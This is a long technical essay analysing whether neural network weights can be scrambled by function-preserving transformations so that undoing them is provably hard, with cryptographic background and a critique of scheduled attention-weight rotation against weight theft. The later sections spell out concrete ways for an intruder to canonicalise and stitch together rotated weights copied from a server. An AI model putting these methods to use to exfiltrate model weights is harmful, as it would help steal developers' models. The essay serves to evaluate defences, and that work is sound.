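# Whether neural network weights can be transformed so that undoing the transformation is provably hard

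## The question, the weights and what a proof of hardness requires

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program performs well. A layer of the network takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and passes the outcome to the next layer. A large language model has dozens of such layers and billions of weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, or train it further, without asking the developer.

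Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, so a developer can swap one set for another without users noticing. Such a swap is called a function-preserving transformation (also a symmetry, gauge transformation or reparameterisation), and the secret random choice that determines the swap is the key. Because the swap is so easy, a developer might use it to hide information, giving an intruder or the owner of a device weights that work but are usefully scrambled. The question is whether any such scrambling can come with a proof, of the kind cryptographers require, that no efficient algorithm undoes it.

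### Changes to the weights that cancel out

Two consecutive layers compute y = W₂φ(W₁x), where φ is the nonlinear function. Row i of W₁ and column i of W₂ belong to the same hidden unit, and the numbering of the hidden units is arbitrary. If P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector, then replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂P⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. This works because φ acts on each entry separately, so φ(Pz) = Pφ(z), and P⁻¹ then restores the original order. A layer with 1,000 hidden units has 1,000! equivalent orderings, a number with 2,568 digits.

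Rescaling works when φ is the ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying all the weights coming into a hidden unit by c and dividing all the weights going out of it by c leaves the network's output unchanged. With c = 10, for example, incoming weights of 2 and −3 and an outgoing weight of 4 become 20, −30 and 0.4.

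The largest set of transformations comes from places where one linear map follows another with no nonlinear function between them, y = BAx. For any invertible matrix M, (BM⁻¹)(MA) = BA, so the developer can replace A with MA and B with BM⁻¹ without changing the output. The attention layers of language models contain such pairs. An attention layer scores how strongly each piece of text x should draw on each other piece z. The score is xᵀW_QᵀW_Kz, where W_Q and W_K are the "query" and "key" matrices (unrelated to a secret key). Because the score depends on these matrices only through the product W_QᵀW_K, it stays the same when the developer replaces W_K with MW_K and W_Q with M⁻ᵀW_Q, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of M.

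In *Secret Coordinates*, a 2026 MIT course report, Choi describes a network's function as corresponding to a class of weight settings, one of which the developer releases. Not every transformation stays within this class. Attention layers run several "heads" in parallel, each with its own pattern of scores, and Choi warns that it is safe to rotate within a head but not to mix different heads arbitrarily.

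Rotations are the most convenient choice of M because they preserve lengths and angles, so they do not make some weights huge and others tiny, and because undoing one takes only a transpose. Here, a matrix R counts as a rotation if RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix, so reflections are included.

Rotations also appear in the standard way to factor a matrix, the singular value decomposition (SVD). It writes any matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ is zero except for a list of non-negative numbers down its diagonal, the singular values. Applied from right to left, these factors rotate the input, stretch it along the axes by the singular values, and rotate the result. If R is another rotation, then RW = (RU)ΣVᵀ, so multiplying W by R leaves the singular values and V unchanged.

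The number of non-zero singular values is the rank of the matrix. A low-rank matrix has few of them, so it can be written as a thin matrix times a wide one, and all its columns lie in a low-dimensional subspace. A full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 16,777,216 numbers to specify, whereas one of rank 16 takes at most 131,072. Inserting an arbitrary invertible M changes the singular values but cannot change the rank. Choi notes that, for the same reason, a model update that is low-rank before a change of basis is low-rank after it. Several schemes in later sections succeed or fail because of quantities like rank, which no key changes.

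### Where the question comes from

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines ways to protect a language model on a server that an intruder has already entered. In one method, credited there to a 2023 document by Buck Shlegeris, the server applies a new random rotation to its attention weights at regular intervals. The hope was that fragments copied before and after a rotation would not fit together. The method failed because the rotations do not change the SVD of the attention product, which gives the intruder a common basis for weights copied at different times.

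In the "Next steps" paragraph that ends an appendix on these scheduled rotations, the four researchers suggest that future work might look for "transformations whose inversion provably lacks efficient algorithms". They mention that they also tried adding noise, which a capable attacker could filter out.

The original question is only this suggestion, and the paper does not define "inversion" or say what a proof would assume. Just before the suggestion, the paper defines success for the attacker, who must stay under the detection threshold, finish in time, and end up with a network that performs above some threshold τ, using in total less than a fraction γ of the compute that training the model took. The attacker does not have to invert the transformation to meet this condition, and succeeds completely with different weights that work as well. So a transformation could be provably hard to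 invert and still do nothing to stop the attacker.

### Exact recovery, equally good weights, and matching

An attacker might have any of three goals. The first is exact recovery, which means finding the weights the developer had before applying the key. The second is less demanding, and is to find any weights that perform equally well. The third applies to an attacker who holds fragments of several versions and wants to match them, which means bringing the fragments into one basis so that they form a single network.

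A developer can make exact recovery impossible, even for an attacker with unlimited computing power, without assuming that any problem is hard. If the original pair of maps is (A, B), the developer draws R uniformly at random from all rotations and hands over (RA, BRᵀ). If the original had instead been another member of the same class, (QA, BQᵀ) for some rotation Q, the developer would have handed over (RQA, BQᵀRᵀ), which is the same expression with RQ in place of R. RQ is also uniformly random, so the weights the attacker sees have the same distribution whichever member was the original, and no computation on them can reveal which it was. The one-time pad, an unbreakable cipher, is secure for the same reason.

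Rotating the weights does not protect the model, because the rotated weights run at the same speed, give the same outputs and can be trained further. An intruder who copies them has the model and does not need the original weights.

Even as a statement about exact recovery, the argument has limits. It needs a uniform distribution over keys, which exists for permutations and rotations but not for the set of all invertible matrices or all positive scale factors. In those sets, some keys have to be likelier than others, so the result can reveal a little about the original. The transformation also hides only which member of the class the original is, so an attacker can still see whatever all members share, such as the singular values of A. Most importantly, the attacker keeps any prior knowledge about the original.

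An attacker often knows a lot about the original weights. Many protected models were fine-tuned from a public base model, and fine-tuning tends to move weights only slightly. Say the base model's matrix is A₀ and the attacker holds A′ = RA, with A close to A₀. Most members of the class look nothing like A₀, so the attacker looks for the rotation R̂ that brings R̂A₀ as close as possible to A′. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has the closed-form solution R̂ = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the SVD of A′A₀ᵀ. Applying R̂ᵀ to A′ then gives a matrix very near A, even though the argument for the random rotation still holds. Choi counts this kind of alignment with a public reference model among the attacks that a keyed release has to face.

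Whether matching is possible depends on what the attacker sees. Suppose an attacker could see and copy only some columns of R₁A from one version and different columns of R₂A from the next. If R₁ and R₂ were independent and uniform, the copied columns would contain no information about the angles between the two sets in A, and matching would be impossible for the same reason as exact recovery. But the attacker that Brown and colleagues describe reads an entire layer in each version, and so can compute the common basis before choosing which pieces to copy.

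### Who holds what

Which of these goals a defender can hope to block depends on where the weights are stored. If a server changes its weights over time, each version has to run as it is, so each complete version is a working model. Anyone who copies one whole version therefore has equally good weights, whatever function-preserving transformation the server uses. The transformation can at most stop someone from combining fragments of different versions into a working model.

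A second setting is a customer's device that contains a secure processor beside an ordinary graphics chip. A secure processor, or trusted execution environment, is hardware whose memory the owner of the device cannot read. It is also slow, so the graphics chip has to do most of the multiplication, and the owner can read everything on the graphics chip. The defender therefore puts masked weights there. A mask is a random or structured term whose effect the key holder later subtracts; here the secure processor holds the key and corrects each result. Only the two chips together compute the right function. The weights on the graphics chip alone compute the wrong one, which means that the defender now has a real chance of denying the attacker equally good weights. (The owner can still feed inputs to the device and train an imitation on the answers, which no mask prevents.)

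When a model is fully published, everyone has working weights by design, and there is no secure chip and no later version. Recovering the function is therefore not an attack, and the secret has to be something else. In Choi's scheme, the secret is the basis in which certain low-compute edits to the model are easy to make. Program obfuscation is a branch of cryptography that rewrites whole programs so that they still run but reveal as little as possible about their internal workings. There, the secret can be nearly everything except the function itself.

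### What a proof would have to contain

Cryptographers first define a security game, which makes "hard to undo" a claim specific enough to be true or false. A challenger draws the weights W from a stated distribution and a key k at random, then gives the attacker the transformed weights and everything else a real attacker would have, such as the public base model or the right to query the network. The attacker has a limited time to compute an answer, which wins if it satisfies a fixed rule.

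In a small example from Choi's report, the challenger publishes a model in secret coordinates and names an editing task. The attacker picks an edit from an agreed family, within a budget B, and wins if the edited model reaches a score τ. Security depends on how the rule defines winning. If the attacker had to name the key to win instead, a random rotation would be perfectly secure, for the reason given above.

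The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker's probability of winning is at most negligibly higher than an attacker could achieve without seeing the transformed weights. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter n, such as the length of the key. "Negligibly higher" means the difference eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant c as n grows. A particular network has one fixed size, so these definitions apply only once the designer specifies n and how the scheme grows with it. For a deployment, one also wants a concrete figure, such as 2¹²⁸ operations for the best known attack.

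The game draws its weights and key at random, so the hardness has to hold on average. This is a stronger requirement than NP-hardness, which concerns the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, an algorithm that solved every instance quickly would also solve thousands of other famous problems quickly. But the hard instances may be rare, in which case NP-hardness doesn't help a defender. Hidden permutations are an example of the difference. An attacker can undo a random reordering of hidden units by sorting them by the length of their incoming weight vectors, because a permutation changes the order of those lengths but not their values. Sorting fails on networks constructed so that all the lengths are equal. Trained networks do not ordinarily have this property, and the attacker only has to undo the permutation of the particular network they are given.

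The basic object that is hard on average is the one-way function, a function f that is easy to compute and hard to invert on a random input. Formally, a polynomial-time algorithm computes f, and for every efficient randomised algorithm 𝒜,

Pr[ f(𝒜(f(x))) = f(x) ] is negligible in n, for x uniformly random among the strings of n bits.

The attacker succeeds by returning any input with the same output as x. The definition would be useless if it required x itself, because the function that sends every string to 0 would then count as hard to invert. Its output gives no information about x, but inverting it is trivial because every string maps to 0.

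Applying this to the rotated weights shows the problem with the original question. The scrambling is a function f(R, A, B) = (RA, BRᵀ). An attacker who sees the output can give the identity matrix as the key and the rotated weights as the original, and f maps that answer to the same output. This works for any family of function-preserving transformations that includes the identity. Such a transformation is therefore trivial to invert in the cryptographic sense, even though finding the actual original weights may be impossible, and neither fact protects the model. For the problem to be meaningful, the definition must restrict the original weights to a recognisable set that excludes the scrambled ones, as code-based cryptography does when it hides a specially structured matrix behind random ones. Alternatively, the scheme must withhold something the attacker needs to run the network.

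The proof itself is nearly always a reduction, a procedure that turns any efficient attack on the scheme into an efficient algorithm for a problem that people already believe to be hard. The procedure takes a random instance of the hard problem, encodes it as transformed weights, runs the attack on them, and translates the attack's answer into a solution. If the problem is hard, no efficient attack exists. The encoded weights must have the same distribution as the real scheme's, or one the attacker cannot tell apart from it, because an attack that works on real weights might fail on weights that are distributed differently.

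A proof of hardness must show that any efficient method for recovering the weights would also give an efficient solution to a hard problem. The converse is easy to confuse with this, but showing that an algorithm for the hard problem would recover the weights proves nothing about security. It describes only one slow attack, and faster ones may exist. When a paper claims a proof of hardness for its weight transformation, as the ArrowCloak paper does, the claim holds only if the proof reduces the hard problem to the attack.

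Proofs and parameters also fail in less obvious ways. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents generate and test attacks on published cryptographic constructions before a human reviewed the findings. Eight constructions failed at parameters or claims their designers had stated. In every case the flaw was in what the designers had built on the underlying hard problem, which was itself untouched. Two patterns recurred. Either a simple public operation (taking a quotient, multiplying by zero) exposed or erased the relation the scheme was supposed to hide, or a random quantity did not have the distribution the designers claimed. In one case, similar to the rotation story, a known weakness let an attacker recover a secret permutation, and plain linear algebra extended the attack to the old decryption key.

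### Noisy equations and pseudorandom masks

Reductions often start from one of two hard problems. Both consist of linear equations with errors in them, which makes them natural candidates for hiding matrices.

In Learning with Errors (LWE) there is a secret vector s of n integers modulo q. The solver receives a uniformly random matrix A with m rows and n columns, and the vector

b = As + e (mod q),

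where the entries of e are small random errors, and has to find s. With q = 17 and s = (3, 5), two of the equations might read 4s₁ + 7s₂ ≈ 14 and 10s₁ + 2s₂ ≈ 5, where the exact right-hand sides would be 13 and 6. Without errors, schoolbook elimination finds s at once. With them, elimination multiplies and adds the errors along with the equations, and before long they cover the whole range from 0 to q − 1 and drown the answer.

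LWE's average-case hardness is also, unusually, supported by a reduction from worst-case problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Oded Regev, who introduced LWE in 2005, showed that for suitable parameters, an algorithm that solved random LWE instances could be used with a quantum computer to solve those lattice problems on every input.

The hardness of LWE depends on the wrap-around at q. Over ordinary real numbers, given enough well-spread equations with small independent errors, the least-squares formula (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀb recovers s to any desired accuracy. Neural network weights approximate real numbers, and the usual rotations of them involve no modulus. A scheme that adds a little noise to matrix products may therefore look a lot like LWE but have none of its hardness.

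Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) has the same form as LWE, b = As + e, over a finite field, in the simplest case the field of two elements, where all arithmetic is on single bits. Nearly every LWE equation is slightly off, whereas each LPN equation is exactly right with probability 1 − τ and otherwise corrupted by a random error. A solver can therefore pick n equations, solve them as if they were all clean, and check the result against the rest. Each try picks only clean equations with probability about (1 − τ)ⁿ. For τ = 0.1 and n = 500, that is roughly one chance in 10²³, but for τ = 1/n it is more than one in three, and the problem is easy. Whether a scheme inherits any hardness from LPN thus depends heavily on how many equations it corrupts, and corrupting a small fraction may not be enough.

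Both problems have a version that asks the solver only to tell the vector b apart from random numbers, and this leads to pseudorandomness. A generator G stretches a short random seed k into a long string. Its output is pseudorandom if for every efficient algorithm D that answers 0 or 1,

| Pr[D(G(k)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1] | is negligible,

where u is a truly uniform string of the same length. The decision version of the LWE assumption states that the pair (A, As + e) is pseudorandom in this sense: no efficient algorithm distinguishes it from (A, u).

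Pseudorandom masks allow a short, complete reduction. Encode the weights as integers modulo q and add a mask M of the same shape. In the game, the attacker names two weight matrices W₀ and W₁, the challenger flips a coin and returns one of them plus M, modulo q, and the attacker guesses which. If M is uniformly random, the sum is also uniformly random regardless of the weights, so the attacker is right with probability exactly ½. Suppose that when a pseudorandom generator produces M, the attacker is right with probability ½ + ε. Then an algorithm D can use the attacker to distinguish the generator's output from random strings. Given a string, D uses it as the mask, plays the challenger's part, and outputs 1 if the attacker guesses correctly. D outputs 1 with probability ½ + ε on the generator's output and ½ on random strings, so ε must be negligible if the generator is pseudorandom.

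Ordinary encryption already hides weights with a proof, but computing with the hidden weights is harder. The graphics chip has to multiply each input x by W + M, and the secure processor, which holds the key, has to subtract Mx from the result. If the mask M has no structure, computing Mx takes as much work as computing Wx, so the secure processor could have computed Wx itself. An attacker may be able to exploit any structure that makes Mx easier to compute.

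### Why every such proof rests on an assumption

No one has proved that one-way functions exist, and an unconditional proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is a famous open question. P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If P = NP, every efficiently computable function f can be inverted one bit at a time. Given an output y of f on some n-bit input, the question "Is there an n-bit x, beginning with 0, such that f(x) = y?" is in NP because a proposed x is easy to check. A fast algorithm could therefore answer it, and the answer would fix a first bit for x. Repeating the question for each later bit, with the earlier bits fixed, would give all of x after n questions. An unconditional proof that LWE or LPN is hard, or that some generator is pseudorandom, would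 also prove P ≠ NP, since each of these would yield a one-way function.

Conversely, a proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough, because it would show that some problems are hard in the worst case but would not by itself provide a function that is hard to invert on average.

P versus NP was still open at the end of November 2026. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported that most computer scientists expect the two classes to differ. They also quoted the cryptographer Nicky Mouha, who said that if the classes are equal, almost all cryptography would become breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice, since the method for breaking it might still be too slow to use. Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, gave P ≠ NP a probability of 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The estimate had dropped from 97% to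 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow algorithms for logical satisfiability must be. It rose a point when both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson expected a proof of P ≠ NP before long and new algorithms that would break some of the cryptosystems now in use.

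Recent findings mostly support the hardness of the plain version of LWE defined above, but weaken the case for some structured variants. Many practical systems save space by using such variants, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in which the matrix A follows an algebraic pattern. In November 2026 Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for some of these whose running time, for a fixed number of structured blocks, is n^O(log n), only a little worse than polynomial. According to the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), the attack is far from practical because it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest standard parameters. This is partly because the speed-up comes as n grows, while the American standards keep n at 256 and add blocks to increase security. Anthropic reported no better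 attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream systems built from unstructured lattices, which CIRG considers meaningful evidence for their security.

*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) solves the decision version of unstructured LWE in time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) when the errors are very small, or when the modulus is very large compared with n. The divisor ln ln n is about 2 for n = 1,000 and grows extremely slowly, so the algorithm is far from efficient. Neither condition covers the case where the modulus and errors both grow like fixed powers of n. CIRG's assessment does not extend to LPN, which is not a lattice problem. The classic attack on LPN, by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman in 2000, takes time 2^O(n/log n) when the noise rate is constant.

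Assumptions that stood for decades can fail. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses with an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered. Those hypotheses concerned small changes in running time, not cryptographic security. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths.

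## Rotating attention weights on a schedule

The scheduled rotations that Brown and colleagues tested go back to a December 2023 document on "model rotation" by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They are a moving-target defence, in which the defender keeps reconfiguring the system so that whatever an intruder has learned soon goes out of date.

The intruder in this setting can read the weights in the server's memory but has time to copy only a small piece of them before they change. Every Δ minutes, a scheduler draws a new random key, wipes the graphics chip's memory and loads a freshly transformed version of the weights. An intrusion lasting T minutes therefore yields fragments of about T/Δ versions. Each fragment is correct within its own version, but different versions use different coordinates. Brown and colleagues claim that as the number of fragments approaches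 the number of neurons in the model, the intruder incurs the full cost of pretraining. They give no proof, and the claim covers only an intruder who copies the fragments unaltered.

### The two symmetries of an attention head

For the query and key matrices of an attention head, the secret key is an invertible matrix O, and the server loads

W_Q′ = O⁻ᵀW_Q and W_K′ = OW_K.

O cancels in the product that determines the scores:

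W_Q′ᵀW_K′ = W_QᵀO⁻¹OW_K = W_QᵀW_K.

Despite the name "model rotation", O need not be a rotation.

Take a head of size 2 with W_Q = [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and W_K equal to the identity, writing each matrix as a list of its rows. Let O = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. Then O⁻ᵀ = [[1, 0], [−1, 1]], and the server loads

W_Q′ = [[2, 0], [−2, 1]] and W_K′ = [[1, 1], [0, 1]].

Both matrices have changed, but W_Q′ᵀW_K′ = [[2, −2], [0, 1]] · [[1, 1], [0, 1]] = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], the same as before.

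The second symmetry involves what a head does after scoring. The head multiplies each piece of text z by a "value" matrix W_V, averages the results using weights computed from the scores, and multiplies the average by an "output" matrix W_O. Because averaging is linear, the server can load N W_V and W_O N⁻¹ for any invertible matrix N, and N again cancels. The scheduler Brown and colleagues describe uses both symmetries.

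This gives the defender many numbers to choose. A model with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and heads of size 64 has 12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648 of them. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, likewise count more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model of 110 million parameters. They also applied such transformations to GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the outputs stayed the same to machine precision.

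The defender has almost no other transformations to use in the attention layer. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui et al., 2026) restates a 2025 theorem about attention layers without rotary position encoding (a complication discussed below). If two such layers compute the same function, one can be turned into the other by reordering the heads and choosing an O and an N for each head. The theorem assumes that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same query-key product, which is true for almost all weights.

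The scheduler also leaves the feed-forward layers unchanged. These sit between the attention layers and, in the original transformer design, hold twice as many weights. They contain a nonlinear function, so a rotation does not cancel inside them, as *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on using these symmetries for compression, also notes. An attacker can combine pieces of these layers from different versions with no extra work, unless the defender shuffles or rescales the hidden units, which the attacker can undo by sorting and normalising them.

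### Undoing the rotation

The intruder's way in is the product G = W_QᵀW_K, which is the same in every version. The intruder computes G from whatever version is in memory and takes its SVD, G = UΣVᵀ. Since G does not depend on O, neither do U, Σ and V. Brown and colleagues then set

W_Q* = W_Q′U and W_K* = W_K′V,

and observe that W_Q*ᵀW_K* = Σ. They seem to credit this step, too, to Shlegeris, so the defence and its weakness may come from the same document.

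The formula does not remove O, because O⁻ᵀ multiplies W_Q from the left while U multiplies it from the right, giving W_Q* = O⁻ᵀW_QU. In the small example, G is already diagonal, so U and V are both the identity and the "canonicalised" matrices are just W_Q′ and W_K′, which still contain O. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on O and use training to deal with this dependence.

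Training is unnecessary for this, because the SVD already contains a complete answer. The intruder can discard W_Q′ and W_K′ and build new matrices from the factors alone:

W_Q° = Σ^½Uᵀ and W_K° = Σ^½Vᵀ.

The product W_Q°ᵀW_K° is UΣVᵀ = G, so W_Q° and W_K° give the same scores as the original matrices, and neither depends on O. In the example, both equal [[√2, 0], [0, 1]] for any O. For a real head, G has at most as many non-zero singular values as the head size, so one keeps only those, and the new matrices have the same shape as the old ones. They are a canonical form, which is a standard representative that anyone can compute from any version of the weights.

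If the vectors passing through the model have 4,096 entries and the heads have size 128, the computation takes roughly a billion arithmetic operations per head, which a laptop can easily do. G is then a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, but the intruder never has to write it out. A QR decomposition splits W_Q′ᵀ into a matrix with perpendicular columns and a 128 × 128 triangular matrix, and a second one does the same for W_K′ᵀ. The intruder then only needs the SVD of the 128 × 128 product of the two triangular matrices. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) considers a similar factorisation as a way to train attention layers without redundant parameters, and judges it impractical because each training update would need two SVDs per layer, whereas an intruder needs only one per head for each version.

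One of the two ambiguities remaining in the SVD is the sign of the singular vectors. If u and v are a matching pair, −u and −v work equally well. The signs cancel within one version, but an intruder who combines a row of W_Q° from one version with the matching row of W_K° from another could get the wrong sign for that row's contribution. A convention can fix the signs, such as requiring the largest entry of each u to be positive.

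If two singular values are equal, applying the same rotation to the corresponding pair of vectors in both U and V gives another valid SVD. If G is the identity, for example, U can be any rotation, with V = U. Exact ties practically never occur in trained weights, but near-ties do. The server stores each version with limited precision, so the products agree only approximately, and near-ties make the singular vectors sensitive to this rounding. The error in a singular vector grows roughly as the rounding error divided by the gap to the nearest singular value.

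An intruder who is worried about this can avoid the SVD altogether and use ordinary elimination. Let K₁ be the square block made of, say, the first 128 columns of W_K′. As long as K₁ is invertible, the matrices

K₁⁻¹W_K′ and K₁ᵀW_Q′

do not depend on O, because changing the key multiplies K₁ by the same O that multiplies the rest of W_K′. There are no signs to choose and ties do not matter. In the example K₁ is [[1, 1], [0, 1]], and the results are the identity and [[2, 0], [0, 1]]. These happen to be the original weights, because the original W_K was already in this standard form.

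Elimination also requires the intruder to see only a small part of each version. To put one column of W_K′ or W_Q′ into standard form, the intruder needs that column and the 128 reference columns, which make up 1/32 of W_K′. So an intruder who can read the same 128 columns in every version can collect the others in any order, over any number of versions. The intruder fails only if their views of successive versions overlap too little, and then mainly because of the limit on what they can read.

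### The layer-stitching experiment

Brown and colleagues obtained working weights differently, using a method from interpretability research that inserts a layer of one network into another. They canonicalised one attention layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba, and put it into the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. The models have different widths, so the team added two matrices, R_Q and R_K, to bridge the dimensions, and trained only those matrices. Within tens of steps, the layer was working and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, had recovered.

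In a full attack, the intruder would next copy the relearned layer into the large model and perhaps fine-tune the neighbouring layers. Brown and colleagues did not carry out that step. They did try canonicalising every layer and relearning the whole model at once, which proved much harder.

The second result shows only that gradient descent on all layers together works poorly from one particular starting point. It is not evidence that the rotation is hard to undo, because elimination is efficient and needs no training. The result also depends on the coordinates used for the weights. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) argues that no standard optimiser is equivariant to these reparameterisations, so two sets of weights that compute the same function can follow different paths once training starts.

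The first result is also weaker than it looks. The host model's other layers were all intact, and an attention layer only adds its output to a running total that bypasses it, so one bad layer does limited damage. Recovering from that damage in tens of steps is encouraging for an attacker, but it does not show that dozens of layers relearned one at a time would form a working model. The case against the defence rests on the algebra and would hold even if both experiments had failed.

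### What rotary position encoding changes

The algebra so far leaves out something that matters for the very models in the experiment. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), they use rotary position encoding, as many current language models do. An attention layer has no built-in sense of word order, and rotary encoding supplies one by turning the query and key vectors through angles that depend on their positions. It groups the entries of a head into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates each plane at its own speed as the position increases. When the model compares two pieces of text a distance τ apart, the score becomes

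xᵀW_QᵀR(τ)W_Kz,

where R(τ) contains the rotations of all the planes.

R(τ) now stands between the two matrices that used to cancel. Applying the key gives W_QᵀO⁻¹R(τ)OW_K, which equals the original W_QᵀR(τ)W_K for all weights only if O commutes with R(τ) for every distance τ. The O in the example does not, so a server that used it as the key on a rotary model would change the model's answers. At distance zero, R is the identity and the product is unchanged. At a distance where R is a quarter turn, [[0, −1], [1, 0]], the original product is [[0, −2], [1, 0]] and the transformed one is [[−2, −4], [1, 1]].

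Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, derive which keys remain available. If all the planes turn at different speeds, O can only rotate each plane and stretch it by a positive factor. Planes that share a speed could also mix with one another. Tran and colleagues prove that for almost all weights these are the only query-key transformations that preserve the function. For a head of size 128, the defender can choose only 128 numbers, an angle and a stretch for each of 64 planes, instead of 128² = 16,384. A defender who uses only rotations can choose 64 numbers instead of 8,128. *GaugeQuant*, which aims to rotate weights into a form that compresses well, reports that this is too little freedom to be useful and leaves the query-key pair unchanged.

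Many models, including Qwen2.5, use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. This restricts the choice further, because the heads in a group must also share their O and N. If 32 query heads share 8 key matrices, the defender picks 8 matrices O instead of 32. Qwen2.5 also adds constant vectors to its queries, keys and values, and the server has to transform these along with the matrices. This is equivalent to attaching each vector to its matrix as an extra column, which is how Tran and colleagues handle them in their experiments.

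With fewer keys, the intruder's job gets easier, although the recipe changes. The factors Σ^½Uᵀ and Σ^½Vᵀ reproduce the scores at distance zero but generally give wrong scores at other distances, because getting from the original weights to these factors takes a matrix that mixes planes. The invariant is no longer one product but, as Yao and colleagues put it, the family W_QᵀR(τ)W_K for all distances τ. (This could account for some of the trouble that Brown and colleagues had in relearning all the layers at once, since their derivation ignores the rotary step. They did not test for it.)

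The intruder can easily find a suitable canonical form by writing each plane's pair of rows as a single row of complex numbers, q for the query matrix and k for the key matrix. A permitted key with stretch s and angle α multiplies k by s·e^(iα) and q by e^(iα)/s. The intruder rescales the two rows to equal length, which removes s, and then rotates both by the same angle until the first entry of k is a positive real number, which removes α. This takes one pass through the weights and no SVD. The resulting weights run in the model immediately because the intruder has used only permitted transformations.

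Tran and colleagues also show that rotary encoding doesn't restrict the value-output pair, so N can still be any invertible matrix there. The SVD factors work unchanged for that pair. When a group of heads shares a value matrix, the intruder stacks the group's output matrices and decomposes the product of the stack with W_V.

### Why a canonical form rules out hardness

The same reasoning applies to any family of function-preserving transformations. Suppose an efficient procedure c maps any weights W to one member of their class, meaning the set of weights the transformations can turn W into, and picks the same member wherever in the class it starts, so that c(gW) = c(W) for every key g. An intruder who applies c to each version gets the same weights every time, so fragments of the results fit together even when they come from different versions. If c also returns the transformations h₁ and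 h₂ that it applied to successive versions W₁ and W₂, the intruder can compute a key that leads from one to the next. Since h₁W₁ = h₂W₂, the key h₂⁻¹h₁ takes W₁ to W₂.

A reduction from a problem such as LWE could not then prove that matching is hard. Someone could use c as the attack in the reduction and solve LWE, so the reduction would show only that LWE is easy. The procedure does not recover the developer's original weights, but the intruder does not need them.

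The number of keys does not matter, and neither does how complicated the transformed weights look. For the same reason, Choi lists canonicalisation among the attacks that limit keyed coordinates for published models. But if nobody knows an efficient canonical form for a family of transformations, the family may be hard to undo, or people may not have looked carefully enough. Cryptographers believe that some equivalence problems of this general kind are hard, including ones about error-correcting codes, because years of attacks on them have failed.

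An intruder often doesn't need a full canonical form. If the defender also shuffles the heads in each layer, for example, the intruder can use an algorithm by Tran and colleagues that puts the heads of two models in the same order. It compares the query-key and value-output products of every pair of heads and finds the assignment with the lowest total difference, in time cubic in the number of heads. Tran and colleagues built it for the harder task of aligning separately trained networks, whose heads never match exactly. In tests with four heads, which have 24 possible orders, the order it chose ranked on average between second and fifth best by loss. Two versions of the same model should be far easier to align, because the products of correctly paired heads differ only by rounding.

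*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) defines a single number for each head, ρ, that measures how strongly the head's scores can vary with distance, relative to their value at distance zero. No permitted key changes ρ. Across four rotary models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, ρ had a rank correlation of between −0.55 and −0.74 with how strongly a head behaves as an induction head, one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. Someone who reads the rotated weights can therefore make a decent guess at which heads are induction heads without running the model.

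### Continuous symmetries and permutations

In an online discussion that predates the paper by Brown and colleagues, a commenter similarly proposed rotating between equivalent sets of weights and guessed which symmetries would work best. The commenter argued that permutations of neurons are discrete and obvious, and that an attacker could compensate for them fairly easily. Continuous symmetries, in which weights in different layers change in ways that offset each other, might be harder to generate and harder for an attacker to reason about.

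For attention layers, the guess was wrong on both counts. The continuous symmetries take one matrix multiplication to apply, and elimination removes them. If anything, continuity helps the attacker, because the unknown O enters the equations linearly and linear equations are easy to solve. With permutations, the attacker must at least solve an assignment problem or find something to sort by. Neither is a real obstacle here, but combinatorial structure is a more plausible source of hardness than smoothness.

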